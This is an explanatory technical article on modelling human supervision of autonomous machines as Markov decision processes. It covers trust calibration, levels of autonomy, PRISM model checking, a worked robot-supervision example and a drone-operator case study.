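# Modelling human–autonomy interaction as a Markov decision process: trust, autonomy levels and verification

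## People and machines sharing control: the concepts needed

Human–autonomy interaction is the study of tasks that a person and a partly autonomous machine carry out together. The person may direct a drone through its mission software, watch over an automated car, or approve the moves of a delivery robot. Whether the task ends safely depends on the machine, the person, and how each responds to the other. Researchers can analyse the two together in a single mathematical model, a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents the person's behaviour as probabilities. For example, a supervisor might notice a fault nine times in ten. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that something goes wrong, or finds the way of controlling the machine that minimises it.

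The answer is about the model, and it applies to the real person and machine only as far as the model's states and probabilities match them.

An accident on 6 December 1999 shows why engineers want to analyse the operator and the machine together. A Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance drone that flies, lands and taxis under automatic control, cut short a test flight because of a temperature problem in its avionics bay. It landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the crew commanded it to taxi. According to *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015), the operator had commanded a speed of 6 knots, but the aircraft accelerated to 155. It ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed.

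The mission planning software set the 155-knot speed. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) explains why, though it does not give the 6-knot figure. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software assigned 155 knots, a speed meant for descent, to the stretch between them. Its developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ that much, but these two did, and the crew did not know what speed the plan contained. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the Global Hawk flight tests, adds that nobody had validated the taxi commands for this contingency and that the staff who prepared the plans were overworked.

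The software performed as designed and the crew gave an ordinary command, but together they wrecked the aircraft's nose. A model of the crew and software would have predicted this only if its builder had known about the altitude rule, or had at least allowed some probability that an unchecked plan contained a wrong speed.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The Global Hawk crew lacked a piece of information, but other failures have more to do with attitude. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

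Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or letting the robot pick up the glass. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An observer can count how often a person relies on a machine but has to infer how much the person trusts it, so some models of trust are partially observable MDPs, in which part of the state is hidden.

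Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Trust can be low and still well calibrated, as when a person keeps a hand near a robot that drops every third glass. Lee and See separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Someone whose trust hardly moves when a machine's success rate falls from 99% to 70% has poor resolution, even if their trust was about right to begin with.

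The models usually represent trust as a number or a short scale such as low, medium and high, and the level of trust affects the probability that the person relies on the machine. A person who over-trusts the machine relies on it more than its ability warrants, and a person who under-trusts it relies on it less than its ability warrants.

### Levels of autonomy

How much a person's trust matters depends on what the machine may do without that person. Engineers have described this with scales since at least the 1970s. A well-known one goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels in their 2000 paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything without help from a computer.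 At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives and the person decides. The higher levels give the computer more and more control, until at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

The usual scale for road vehicles, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. Level 1 automates either steering or speed control and Level 2 automates both, but at both levels the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, and the user need not watch but must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 removes that duty within a limited set of conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and Level 5 removes those limits. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the scale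 is still the most widely used, that it is not as clear as its audiences need, and that a clearly better replacement is hard to devise.

An SAE level specifies the user's role in the system's design, regardless of what the user actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The human model must therefore include how often people do what their role requires, because this can't be inferred from the level.

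The later sections use a scale of four levels from Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*:

- No autonomy: the person carries out the action by hand.
- Verified autonomy: the machine proposes an action and must receive the person's approval before it starts.
- Supervised autonomy: the machine acts while a person watches, ready to intervene.
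- Unsupervised autonomy: the machine acts with no person involved.

SAE Level 2 corresponds roughly to supervised autonomy, and Level 4 to unsupervised autonomy within set conditions. Level 3 has no exact counterpart, because its user doesn't have to watch but must take over when asked. Basich and colleagues also assign a level to each action in each situation, whereas SAE International assigns one to a vehicle feature. Under their scheme, a robot could cross an empty corridor unsupervised but request approval before opening a door.

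### Markov decision processes

An MDP has a set of states. Each state describes the situation at one moment in as much detail as the model needs. It might include where the robot is, whether the person is watching and how much battery remains. Every state has one or more available actions. For each action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities add up to 1.

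*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses a robot on a six-cell grid as an example. In cell s₁, the controller can choose to move east or southeast. If it chooses east, the robot moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The notation δ(s, a)(s′) means the probability that the next state is s′ when the controller takes action a in state s, so δ(s₁, east)(s₁) = 0.4. Labels mark a goal location and a hazard location, so an analyst can ask how likely the robot is to reach the goal without entering the hazard.

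A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many papers, including this one, call it a "strategy". Once a policy fixes every choice, only probabilities remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. For example, if the policy always chooses east in s₁, the probability that the robot is still stuck there after three attempts is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Without a policy, this probability is undefined because the controller could also choose southeast.

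The Markov assumption is that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the system got there. People tire, learn and remember, so a Markov model of a person must include the relevant part of the past in the state. Feng and colleagues modelled a drone operator who steers a camera over a series of targets and grows tired. They added a counter to the state for the number of camera tasks completed so far. In one of their settings, an operator with a light workload captures a good image with probability 0.9 until the counter reaches ten; from then on, fatigue multiplies that probability by 0.7, reducing it to 0.63. The Markov property still holds because the counter records all the history that affects fatigue in this model.

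Such memory makes the model larger. A counter that runs from 0 to 10 can multiply the number of states by eleven, and each further trait of the person multiplies it again. In this study, the drone alone had 63 states, while the joint model of drone and operator generally had around 60,000, which was still small for the software the team used.

### Choice and chance

What happens next in an MDP depends on choices and chance events. The model leaves choices, such as those made by the robot's controller, open for a policy to settle. Chance events, such as a wheel slipping, follow given probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also class the presence of humans as a matter of chance, along with noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware.

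A model can treat a person's action as a chance event, even though people make choices. Consider an automated car that fails to detect an obstacle on 10% of trips, with a driver who can always prevent the collision by braking. If the model leaves braking open as a choice, the lowest achievable probability of a collision is zero, if the driver always brakes, and the highest is 10%, if the driver never does. If the model instead has the driver brake in time with probability 0.8, the probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

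The zero is the worrying answer because it looks like a proof of safety but depends on letting the optimisation choose the driver's decisions.

An ordinary MDP cannot avoid this problem by itself, because a single policy settles all its open choices, no matter who makes them in reality. Feng and colleagues faced this problem with a drone whose operator, rather than its software, picks the next road at certain checkpoints. If they had left those decisions open, the computed flight plan would have relied on the operator's cooperation. They therefore gave the operator's decisions probabilities, which an analyst might estimate from training logs.

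Where no such data exist, another option is a stochastic game, a model in which a second player makes the operator's choices, with no probabilities assigned to them, and the drone's policy has to work whatever that player does. This caution can make missions much longer. With probabilities for the operator's decisions, the shortest expected time for a mission over three waypoints was about 400 time units in one setting. In the game, with an operator who never left a checkpoint decision to the drone, it was around 3,500. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the game also let the operator choose the angle at which the drone left or approached a waypoint. Feng and colleagues also say that their operator data are fictional. Still, a difference of this size suggests that the assumption about the person can affect the result more than most details of the machine.

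### What a probabilistic model checker does

A probabilistic model checker takes a model, such as an MDP, and a requirement written in a formal logic, such as PCTL. PCTL can express statements like "the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8". The software constructs the states the model can reach and calculates the relevant probability numerically, taking into account every path the model allows.

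In verification, analysts check whether a requirement holds under every possible policy. This is useful when they do not know, or do not want to assume, how the controller will behave. They can also have software compute a policy that meets the requirement, or the best policy, such as the one most likely to reach the goal while avoiding the hazard. Researchers often call this synthesis.

Simulation also works on a model, but it runs the model many times with random draws and counts the outcomes. It handles rare events poorly. If an accident happens on average once in 100,000 tasks, there is a better than one in three chance that 100,000 simulated tasks will contain no accident. Simulation also needs a policy to run, so it cannot by itself cover all policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a variant called statistical model checking, which estimates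 the answer by simulation and gives a statistical guarantee of its accuracy. This variant works particularly well for Markov chains, where no choices remain open, and for requirements with a time limit.

Testing means running the real machine, ideally with real people. It can expose things that nobody thought to put in a model, as the taxi run at Edwards did with the altitude rule. But tests cover only the situations that happen to arise or that someone thinks to arrange. The Global Hawk accident came on the test programme's 41st sortie, and the previous forty had not revealed the fault. A model checker would have covered every combination of events in its model, but nothing outside it. The two methods miss different faults, which is a good reason to use them together.

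### How people came into the models

The method was first applied to computer programs. In the 1980s researchers developed algorithms to compute the probability that a randomised program, one that tosses coins as it runs, meets its specification. They wanted to establish that such programs were correct, which is hard to do by hand when several run at once. PCTL and applications to the reliability of computer networks followed in the 1990s. Researchers then became more interested in using MDPs to compute controllers that meet a specification from the start, and robotics has become a main field for this work in recent years. Models began to include human operators in the 2010s, with the 2015 drone study by Feng and colleagues among the early examples. The September 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes mature software and a growing range of models, including games, models with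 hidden state, and models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. It devotes a section to human behaviour, which it still calls a challenge for formal verification. The section's examples include patients with insulin pumps, pharmacy procedures, users of a phone app, drone operators, and a driver-assistance system that interacts with a simulated driver. Some of this work, such as the app study, models only people's habits, while the drone and driver-assistance studies combine a human model with a model of the machine.

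## The whole procedure on a small example

In this example, a robot does five tasks in a row while a supervisor watches. The scenario and its numbers are invented. The example is small enough to check with a pocket calculator and covers every step of the procedure: describing the person and the machine, computing the risk, comparing policies, and writing the model down for a model checker.

In each task the robot makes an error with probability 0.1. The supervisor's trust is either low or high, and it starts low. A supervisor with low trust watches closely and catches an error with probability 0.9. With high trust the supervisor looks away more often, and the probability falls to 0.5. A caught error does no harm, but a missed one is an accident and ends the run.

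Trust changes with what the supervisor sees. After a successful task, low trust becomes high with probability 0.3, while high trust stays high. After a caught error, trust is low, whatever it was before. The probability of an accident within the five tasks must be at most 5%.

### The risk under supervision alone

Suppose first that the robot works at supervised autonomy throughout. It then has no choices to make, so the joint model of robot and supervisor is a Markov chain. A task that begins with low trust can end in four ways:

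- The robot succeeds and trust rises: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- The robot succeeds and trust stays low: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
- The robot errs and the supervisor catches the error: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- The robot errs and the supervisor misses the error: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Two of these outcomes leave trust low, with a combined probability of 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. A task that begins with high trust succeeds with probability 0.90 and leaves trust high. The supervisor catches an error and trust drops to low with probability 0.05, and an accident occurs with probability 0.05.

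Now let a(n) be the probability of getting through n more tasks without an accident when trust is low, and b(n) the same probability when trust is high. With no tasks left nothing can go wrong, so a(0) = b(0) = 1. With n + 1 tasks left, the run must survive the next task and then the n that follow, starting from whatever level of trust the next task leaves behind:

a(n + 1) = 0.72a(n) + 0.27b(n)

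b(n + 1) = 0.05a(n) + 0.90b(n)

The coefficients in the first line add up to 0.99 and those in the second to 0.95. The remaining 0.01 and 0.05 are the chances of an accident in the next task. For two tasks starting from low trust, for example, a(2) = 0.72 × 0.99 + 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.9693. Repeating this calculation gives the following values.

| Tasks left | Survival from low trust, a(n) | Survival from high trust, b(n) |
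|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | 0.9693 | 0.9045 |
| 3 | 0.9421 | 0.8625 |
| 4 | 0.9112 | 0.8234 |
| 5 | 0.8784 | 0.7866 |

The probability of an accident over five tasks is therefore 1 − 0.8784, or 12.2%, well over the limit. If trust had stayed low throughout, it would have been 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, just under the limit. The robot errs equally often in both cases, so the difference of 7.3 percentage points is due to the growth of trust.

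The risk rises during the run. The probability that the accident happens in the first task is 1.0%, compared with 2.1% for the second and 3.3% for the fifth. In a much longer run, the chance of an accident in the next task would level off at about 4.3%. In a trial, an engineer who gave each supervisor only one task would measure an accident rate of 1%, assume the same rate for all five tasks, and conclude that the system met its requirement.

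The answer may depend on the invented rules for trust, and there is some evidence on such rules. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors. They let trust respond differently to good and poor performance, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. Trust also falls faster than it rises in the example, but the difference is extreme.

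*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison, and also uses two levels of trust. It estimated from 16 participants in an online experiment that trust starts low with probability 0.94. A successful delivery raised low trust to high with probability 0.21, fairly close to the invented 0.3. But high trust stayed high after a failure with probability between 0.67 and 0.88, depending on how the robot accounted for the failure, whereas in the example a caught error always makes it low. If the example used 0.21 for the rise and kept trust high after a caught error with probability 0.8, the risk over five tasks would be 10.6% instead of 12.2%, which would not change the conclusion.

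The catch rate at high trust has a larger effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7, with everything else as in the original example, lowers the risk to 8.5%. Mangalindan and colleagues did not measure this rate, because their participants decided whether to send the robot alone rather than watching it for errors. An analyst who knows the rate only as a range can use an interval MDP.

### Letting the robot ask first

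The model becomes an MDP when the robot can choose how to act. Before each task, it can either act under supervision, as before, or propose its next action and wait for approval, which is verified autonomy. Asking for approval leaves trust unchanged and cuts the risk of an accident to 0.5% per task, as if the supervisor approved one faulty proposal in twenty. It also takes up the supervisor's time, so the aim is to meet the 5% limit with as few requests as possible.

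The simplest safe policy is to always ask. The probability of an accident is then 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%, and the expected number of questions is 4.95, slightly below five because an accident ends the run.

A robot that can observe the supervisor's trust can do better by asking only when trust is high. Once trust rises, it stays high, because the robot then always asks and asking doesn't change trust. The probability of survival from high trust is therefore 0.995ⁿ, and the recursion for low trust becomes a(n + 1) = 0.72a(n) + 0.27 × 0.995ⁿ. This gives a(5) = 0.9610, an accident risk of 3.9%.

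The expected number of questions follows from the same kind of recursion. Let c(n) be the expected number with n tasks left and low trust, and d(n) the number with high trust, both zero when no tasks remain:

c(n + 1) = 0.72c(n) + 0.27d(n)

d(n + 1) = 1 + 0.995d(n)

The result is c(5) = 2.03. The robot meets the limit with fewer than half the questions.

The saving comes from asking questions where they reduce risk most. A question lowers the risk in that task from 1% to 0.5% when trust is low and from 5% to 0.5% when trust is high, a reduction nine times as large. Supervisors may find this odd, because the robot interrupts them more once they trust it.

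The policy also depends on the optimistic assumption that supervisors with high trust read proposals as carefully as those with low trust. If high-trust supervisors approved one in ten faulty proposals, the accident risk would be 4.9%. At one in five, it would be 6.9% and the policy would fail. Always asking would still give a risk of 2.5%, because trust starts low and stays low under that policy. Before choosing this policy over always asking, an engineer would want to know how often trusting supervisors approve proposals without properly checking them.

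### When the robot cannot see trust

A robot that cannot observe trust could follow a fixed schedule of two supervised tasks followed by three questions. The probability of surviving the supervised tasks is a(2) = 0.9693, and the probability of surviving the questions is 0.995³. The accident risk is therefore 1 − 0.9693 × 0.995³, or 4.5%. The expected number of questions is 2.89. A third supervised task would raise the risk to 6.7%, which is over the limit.

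Asking the three questions before the two supervised tasks leaves the risk at 4.5%, because questions neither raise nor lower trust. The expected number of questions rises from 2.89 to 2.99, but only because some runs with the questions last end in an accident before the robot reaches them. Minimising a count that stops at an accident always favours accidents slightly, and the 5% limit keeps this in check. An analyst could avoid the effect by also counting the questions that an accident cuts off.

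A fixed schedule also ignores what the robot observes. The robot can't see trust, but it sees when the supervisor steps in, and in this model a caught error means that trust is now low. A better policy is to work under supervision until two tasks in a row have succeeded, and to ask from then on. A caught error restarts the count. This policy lowers the expected number of questions to 2.63, with an accident risk of 4.8%.

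Seeing trust saves the robot 0.86 questions per run if we compare the two simplest policies, asking at high trust (2.03 questions) and the fixed schedule (2.89). The robot that sees trust is also safer. A fairer comparison is between the best possible policies with and without sight of trust, both at exactly the 5% limit. These need 1.73 and 2.56 questions, a difference of 0.83. Asking supervisors before every task how far they trust the robot would not be worthwhile, since it would add up to five questions to save less than one. An estimate drawn from behaviour the robot can observe anyway would not need these extra questions.

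In other small models, the effect of hiding information varies widely. The manual of the model checker PRISM includes a guessing game in which the best policy wins with probability 0.6 when the number to be guessed is hidden, and with certainty when it is visible. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, analyse a children's game about picking fruit before a raven arrives. Hiding the trees from the players does not lower their chance of winning, because they can count what they have picked. It matters only if another player secretly removes some fruit before the start, and the chance of winning then drops from 0.666 to 0.660. The supervised robot lies between these cases, because it can keep a partial count of the events that affect trust but never observes the moment when trust rises.

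### Cheaper policies: memory and chance

If the robot asks only at high trust, the risk is 3.9%, which is 1.1 percentage points below the permitted 5%. The robot could occasionally skip a question and still stay within the limit.

Suppose the robot skips the question in the second task. Trust is high by then in only 27% of runs, so this adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk. The expected number of questions falls to 1.70, but the accident risk rises to 5.1%, just over the limit. If the robot instead skips that question at random with probability 0.9, the risk is 4.99% and the expected number of questions is 1.73. The lowest expected number for any policy within the limit, reached by skipping slightly more often, also rounds to 1.73.

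The best policy here involves a random choice because it has to balance two aims, few questions and few accidents. The robot's fixed options are either a little too risky or more cautious than they need to be, and a random choice between them meets the limit exactly. Volk and colleagues explain that a policy that only maximises the probability of reaching some set of states needs no memory or randomisation, just a fixed action for each state. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows that policies with several objectives may need both randomisation and memory, and gives efficient algorithms for such problems.

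A policy that uses memory can sometimes replace one that chooses at random, a trade-off that *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) also notes. Suppose the robot asks whenever trust is high, except in the third task if trust became high during the second. The robot has to remember when trust rose, because the model's state in the third task is the same whether that happened during the second task or earlier. This policy involves no random choice, keeps the risk at 4.8% and needs 1.80 questions on average.

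| Policy | Accident within five tasks | Expected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 12.2% | 0 |
| Always ask | 2.5% | 4.95 |
| Ask when trust is high | 3.9% | 2.03 |
| Same, but skip the third-task question if trust has just risen | 4.8% | 1.80 |
| Same, but skip the second-task question nine times in ten | 5.0% | 1.73 |
| Trust hidden: two supervised tasks, then three questions | 4.5% | 2.89 |
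| Trust hidden: supervised until two successes in a row, then ask | 4.8% | 2.63 |

Choosing at random whether to ask gives the fewest questions, 0.3 fewer per run than always asking at high trust, but a designer could reasonably prefer the simpler rule. The random choice uses up the whole margin of safety, and the model's numbers are at best estimates. It would also be awkward to explain after an accident that the robot had skipped the question at random.

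All these policies depend on a model whose probabilities the designer sets in advance. Basich and colleagues' robots instead learn from people's feedback which level of autonomy suits each situation.

### The same model in PRISM

Nobody would do this arithmetic by hand for a model with thousands of states. PRISM is a free, open-source model checker whose current version, 4.11, came out in October 2026. In its language the whole example takes about 20 lines:

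```
mdp
const double err  = 0.1;    // the robot makes an error
const double low  = 0.9;    // catch rate at low trust
const double high = 0.5;    // catch rate at high trust
const double up   = 0.3;    // a success turns low trust high
const double slip = 0.005;  // an accident although the robot asked

module joint
  k : [0..5] init 0;        // tasks completed
  t : [0..1] init 0;        // trust: 0 = low, 1 = high
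  acc : bool init false;    // true after an accident

  [act] !acc & k<5 & t=0 -> (1-err)*up:(k'=k+1)&(t'=1) + (1-err)*(1-up):(k'=k+1)
                          + err*low:(k'=k+1) + err*(1-low):(acc'=true);
  [act] !acc & k<5 & t=1 -> (1-err):(k'=k+1) + err*high:(k'=k+1)&(t'=0)
                          + err*(1-high):(acc'=true);
  [ask] !acc & k<5 -> (1-slip):(k'=k+1) + slip:(acc'=true);
  [done] acc | k=5 -> true;
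endmodule
label "accident" = acc;
rewards "questions" [ask] true : 1; endrewards
```

Each command begins with the name of an action in square brackets. The condition under which the action is available comes between the brackets and the arrow. The possible outcomes follow the arrow, each with its probability, and a prime marks a variable's new value. The first command contains the four outcomes at low trust listed earlier. Both "act" and "ask" are available while tasks remain and there has been no accident, and this choice makes the model an MDP. The last line adds 1 to a running total for every question. PRISM's term for such a total is a reward, even when the aim is to keep it low.

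The model has 20 reachable states. In nine of them the robot has a choice, so there are 2⁹ = 512 policies that assign a fixed action to each, before any use of memory or chance. Three queries cover the main results:

```
Pmax=? [ F "accident" ]
Pmin=? [ F "accident" ]
multi(R{"questions"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "accident" ])
```

The letter F means "eventually". The first query returns the highest accident probability under any policy, 12.2%. This occurs when the robot never asks, so the requirement does not hold for every policy. The second returns the lowest, 2.5%, which occurs when the robot always asks, so at least one policy meets the requirement. The third solves the design problem by finding the smallest expected number of questions among all policies that keep the accident probability at or below 5%, which is the 1.73 found above. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*,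 which gives the code for the drone study by Feng and colleagues, uses a similar query to weigh mission time against visits to restricted zones.

To evaluate one policy, the modeller removes the choices it rules out. If the policy is to ask only at high trust, this means deleting the second "act" command and adding the condition t=1 to "ask". The file now describes a Markov chain, and the modeller then changes its first word from "mdp" to "dtmc". It is easy to change that word and forget to remove the choices. In a "dtmc" model, PRISM chooses with equal probability among all commands available in a state. The unedited example would therefore describe a robot that chooses at random between acting and asking before every task. Its accident risk would be 5.9%, which is plausible enough for the mistake to go unnoticed.

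When trust is hidden, the modeller changes the model's first word to "pomdp" and lists the variables the policy may see. The list leaves out trust but includes a new variable that records whether the supervisor has just caught an error. PRISM does not offer the two-objective query for POMDPs. One way round this is to count each accident as a fixed number of questions and minimise the expected total. If an accident counts as 50 questions, the policy with the lowest total is the one already described, which works under supervision until two tasks in a row have succeeded and then asks. The weight given to accidents is only used to find the policy, so the modeller still has to check the resulting accident risk, here 4.8%, against the limit and increase the weight if the risk is too high.

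## Modelling the human operator and joining the model to the machine's

The five-task example used an assumed rate for how often its supervisor catches errors. A model of a real task needs such a rate for everything the person does, and it must also specify how the person and the machine affect each other. The drone study by Feng and colleagues does both, and its code is public, so readers can trace how it reached its results.

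In the study, a drone surveys a road network with six waypoints, w1 to w6. It circles at each waypoint while its camera photographs a target. Nine road points, r1 to r9, lie on the roads between the waypoints. A few places are in restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. At the time, such missions required at least two people, one to fly and one to work the camera. Feng and colleagues assume that software does most of the flying, which leaves one operator to get a good image at every waypoint and choose the next road at the checkpoints w2, w5 and w6.

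### The operator as a set of probabilities

The operator model repeats the same steps for each image:

1. The operator's workload is low or high, with probability 0.5 each.
2. The operator captures a good image with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload.
3. The task counter goes up by one. Once it reaches the fatigue threshold of ten, both probabilities are 0.7 times as large.
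4. After a bad image, the drone circles and the operator tries again. After a good one, the drone may leave, and at a checkpoint the operator picks its road according to fixed probabilities.

Every step is a matter of chance, so the human model is a Markov chain.

The operator model's structure follows findings from human-factors research. People make more errors under stress and fewer as they become proficient. In one study of tasks that demand constant watchfulness, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial level. The discount of 0.7 fits that range. But the parameters are "fictional numbers", so the results show what the method can compute and are not evidence about any real drone crew.

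A modeller can work out which parameters matter even when their values are fictional. A fresh operator succeeds with probability 0.85 on average, and so needs 1.18 attempts per waypoint. Each extra circuit takes 10 time units, so the expected delay is about 2 units. A tired operator succeeds with probability 0.595, and the delay rises to about 7 units. Flying between neighbouring points takes 60 units. Fatigue therefore adds about 5 units per waypoint, while one unhelpful choice of road can add several flights of 60 units each. This agrees with Feng and colleagues, who varied the parameters and found that the road choices changed the results most, the accuracy less, and fatigue apparently least.

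### The drone model and the combination

The drone model has 63 states, one for each place the drone can be: six waypoints, nine road points, and eight points around each waypoint (48 in total) for the angle of approach. At a road point, or at a waypoint that is not a checkpoint, the drone's software chooses where to go next, and the policy specifies these choices.

The two models combine through shared actions. If an action appears in both, the operator and the drone take it together, and the probabilities of their separate outcomes multiply:

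δ((h, m), a)((h′, m′)) = δ_H(h, a)(h′) × δ_M(m, a)(m′)

Here h is the operator's state, m is the drone's, and δ_H and δ_M are the transition probabilities of the two separate models. If an action appears in only one model, the other model's state does not change.

In the code on the PRISM website, one shared action is "go", with which the drone leaves a waypoint. The operator picks a road, and the drone picks one of eight exit angles with equal probability. If the operator picks r7 with probability 0.5, the drone leaves towards r7 at a given angle with probability 0.5 × 1/8 = 1/16 in the joint model. The operator judges images and the drone flies along roads in separate, unshared actions.

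Multiplying the two outcomes' probabilities is correct only if the outcomes are independent given the current joint state. Otherwise, the modeller has to make one depend on the other explicitly. In the drone model, for instance, the angle of approach does not affect the chance of a good image, although the team introduced the angles because some give a better view. To include that effect, a modeller would have to make the operator's accuracy depend on the drone's state.

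Shared actions can also remove behaviour by accident, because a shared action is available only when both models allow it. If the drone model lacks a "wait" action in some state, the operator in the joint model cannot ask for another circuit there, however bad the image. The software reports an error only if a state has no actions left, so a few random simulations of the joint model are worth running to check that the operator can still do everything the separate human model allows.

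The joint model needs about 60,000 states because it must also record the task counter, the workload, the image quality, the operator's last choice of road and the waypoints already visited. Its policy may use all of this information, which is not a problem for the drone because it can count images itself and the workload is redrawn each time.

### What the joint model computed

One mission starts at w1 and must also cover w2 and w6. The aims are to finish quickly and to stay out of the restricted zones. With the accuracy and fatigue values above, the fastest policy takes about 400 time units and makes 0.75 visits to restricted zones on average. A policy with no visits needs at least 1,040 units. The operator can choose a point on the Pareto curve between these extremes, where improving on one aim means doing worse on the other.

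The direct road from w2 to w6 runs through r7 and then r8, which is in a restricted zone. A short calculation from the published code reproduces all three figures if we assume that the operator at w2 picks r7 half the time and r5, r6 and r9 one-sixth of the time each.

In the fastest policy, the drone flies from w1 to w2. It then takes the direct road if the operator picks r7, or goes around through w1 if the operator picks r9. If the operator picks r5 or r6, which lead away from w6, the drone turns back at the road point and returns to w2 for a new decision. The policy takes 6.5 flights on average, or 390 time units, plus about 5 for circling, and the drone crosses the zone in 75% of missions.

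To stay out of the zone altogether, the drone must also turn back at r7 and keep returning to w2 until the operator happens to pick r9. That takes 17 flights on average, or 1,020 time units, and the drone spends the rest of the time circling.

The safe policy works by overruling the operator an average of five times per mission and waiting each time for a different answer. The modelled operator does not react to this, because nothing in the state records that the drone has just turned back. A real operator would probably work out what was happening after the second time, and might pick r9 at once, insist on r7 or report a fault. The figure of 1,040 depends on the operator having no memory of these reversals, an assumption that does not appear in any list of the model's parameters. Reading through a computed policy step by step is a good way to find such assumptions.

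The model can also produce plans for individual operators, whose habits alone can change the best order of the waypoints. In a second version of the mission, the aim is to save fuel, and each flight between neighbouring points uses one unit. A cautious operator, who avoids restricted zones, always picks r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best plan is then to visit w6 first, return through w1 and finish at w2, which uses 8 units. A less cautious operator picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6. The drone should then visit w2 first and let the operator send it through the restricted zone to w6, which uses 5 units. Each plan ends at the checkpoint where that operator's choice would have been unhelpful, so the operator never has to make it.

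### What goes wrong if the operator's choices stay open

If the solver can make the operator's choices, it makes them in the machine's favour, as in the example of the driver who could always brake. When the choice at w2 is left open in the calculation above, the solver has the operator pick r9 on the first visit. The zone-free mission then takes seven flights, or about 425 time units with circling, instead of 1,040. This is the correct minimum for the model, but only an operator who knows the plan and follows it would achieve it.

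Feng and colleagues assign probabilities to these choices, which works only when there is enough evidence to estimate the probabilities. Besides training logs, they suggest cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods for finding out how experienced staff respond to events. A modeller could also store an operator's habits by type of place, such as taking the bridge at a three-way crossing half the time, and reuse them on new maps.

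### The game: an operator who may do anything

Operators sometimes redirect a drone for reasons that are not recorded in any log. Feng and colleagues model this case with their stochastic game. The operator's accuracy and workload are still random, but the operator now freely chooses the roads at checkpoints and the angles at waypoints. The team does not regard operators as hostile, but a guarantee that holds for every possible operator also covers a well-meaning one who redirects the drone for an unforeseen reason.

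If the model places no limit on the operator, it cannot guarantee that the drone will cover all six waypoints, because the operator could send it from w2 to w6 to w5 and back to w2 forever. To exclude this, the team introduces a delegation probability, which is the chance that the operator leaves a checkpoint decision to the drone. This is a much weaker assumption than a probability for every road. The delegation probability also does not depend on the map, so an analyst could estimate it by counting how often operators delegated on past missions.

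In the three-waypoint mission, the drone's best policy is to fly to w2 and, whenever the operator sends it the wrong way, to turn back in case the operator then delegates. If the operator delegates with probability p, the worst-case flying time is 180 + 120/p time units. This is 300 if the operator always delegates, 420 if p is 0.5 and 1,380 if p is 0.1.

The figure of about 3,500 time units for an operator who delegates nothing is hard to square with the model, because the formula has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The published map points the same way. If the drone goes to w6 first, an operator who answers r3 at both w6 and w5 can keep it away from w2 for good, and a similar trick works if it goes to w2 first. The 3,500 is therefore better read as "very long" than as a guaranteed maximum. (The published game code also contains a slip, which the section on testing takes up.)

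### Admissible operating regions

The analyst must know the operator's exact probabilities to use the MDP, but needs no information about them to use the game. Feng and colleagues propose an intermediate option called an admissible operating region, a set of probability distributions within which the operator's behaviour is supposed to stay.

At a checkpoint with three roads, X, Y and Z, every way of dividing probability among the roads is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "always X", "always Y" and "always Z". In the unrestricted game the operator can choose any point in the triangle, while an MDP fixes a single point. An admissible operating region is a smaller triangle inside the large one, whose corners are three distributions that describe, for instance, the most extreme habits seen in training. In the game restricted to this region, the operator picks one of these corners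 or a mixture of them, and the road is then drawn at random from that distribution.

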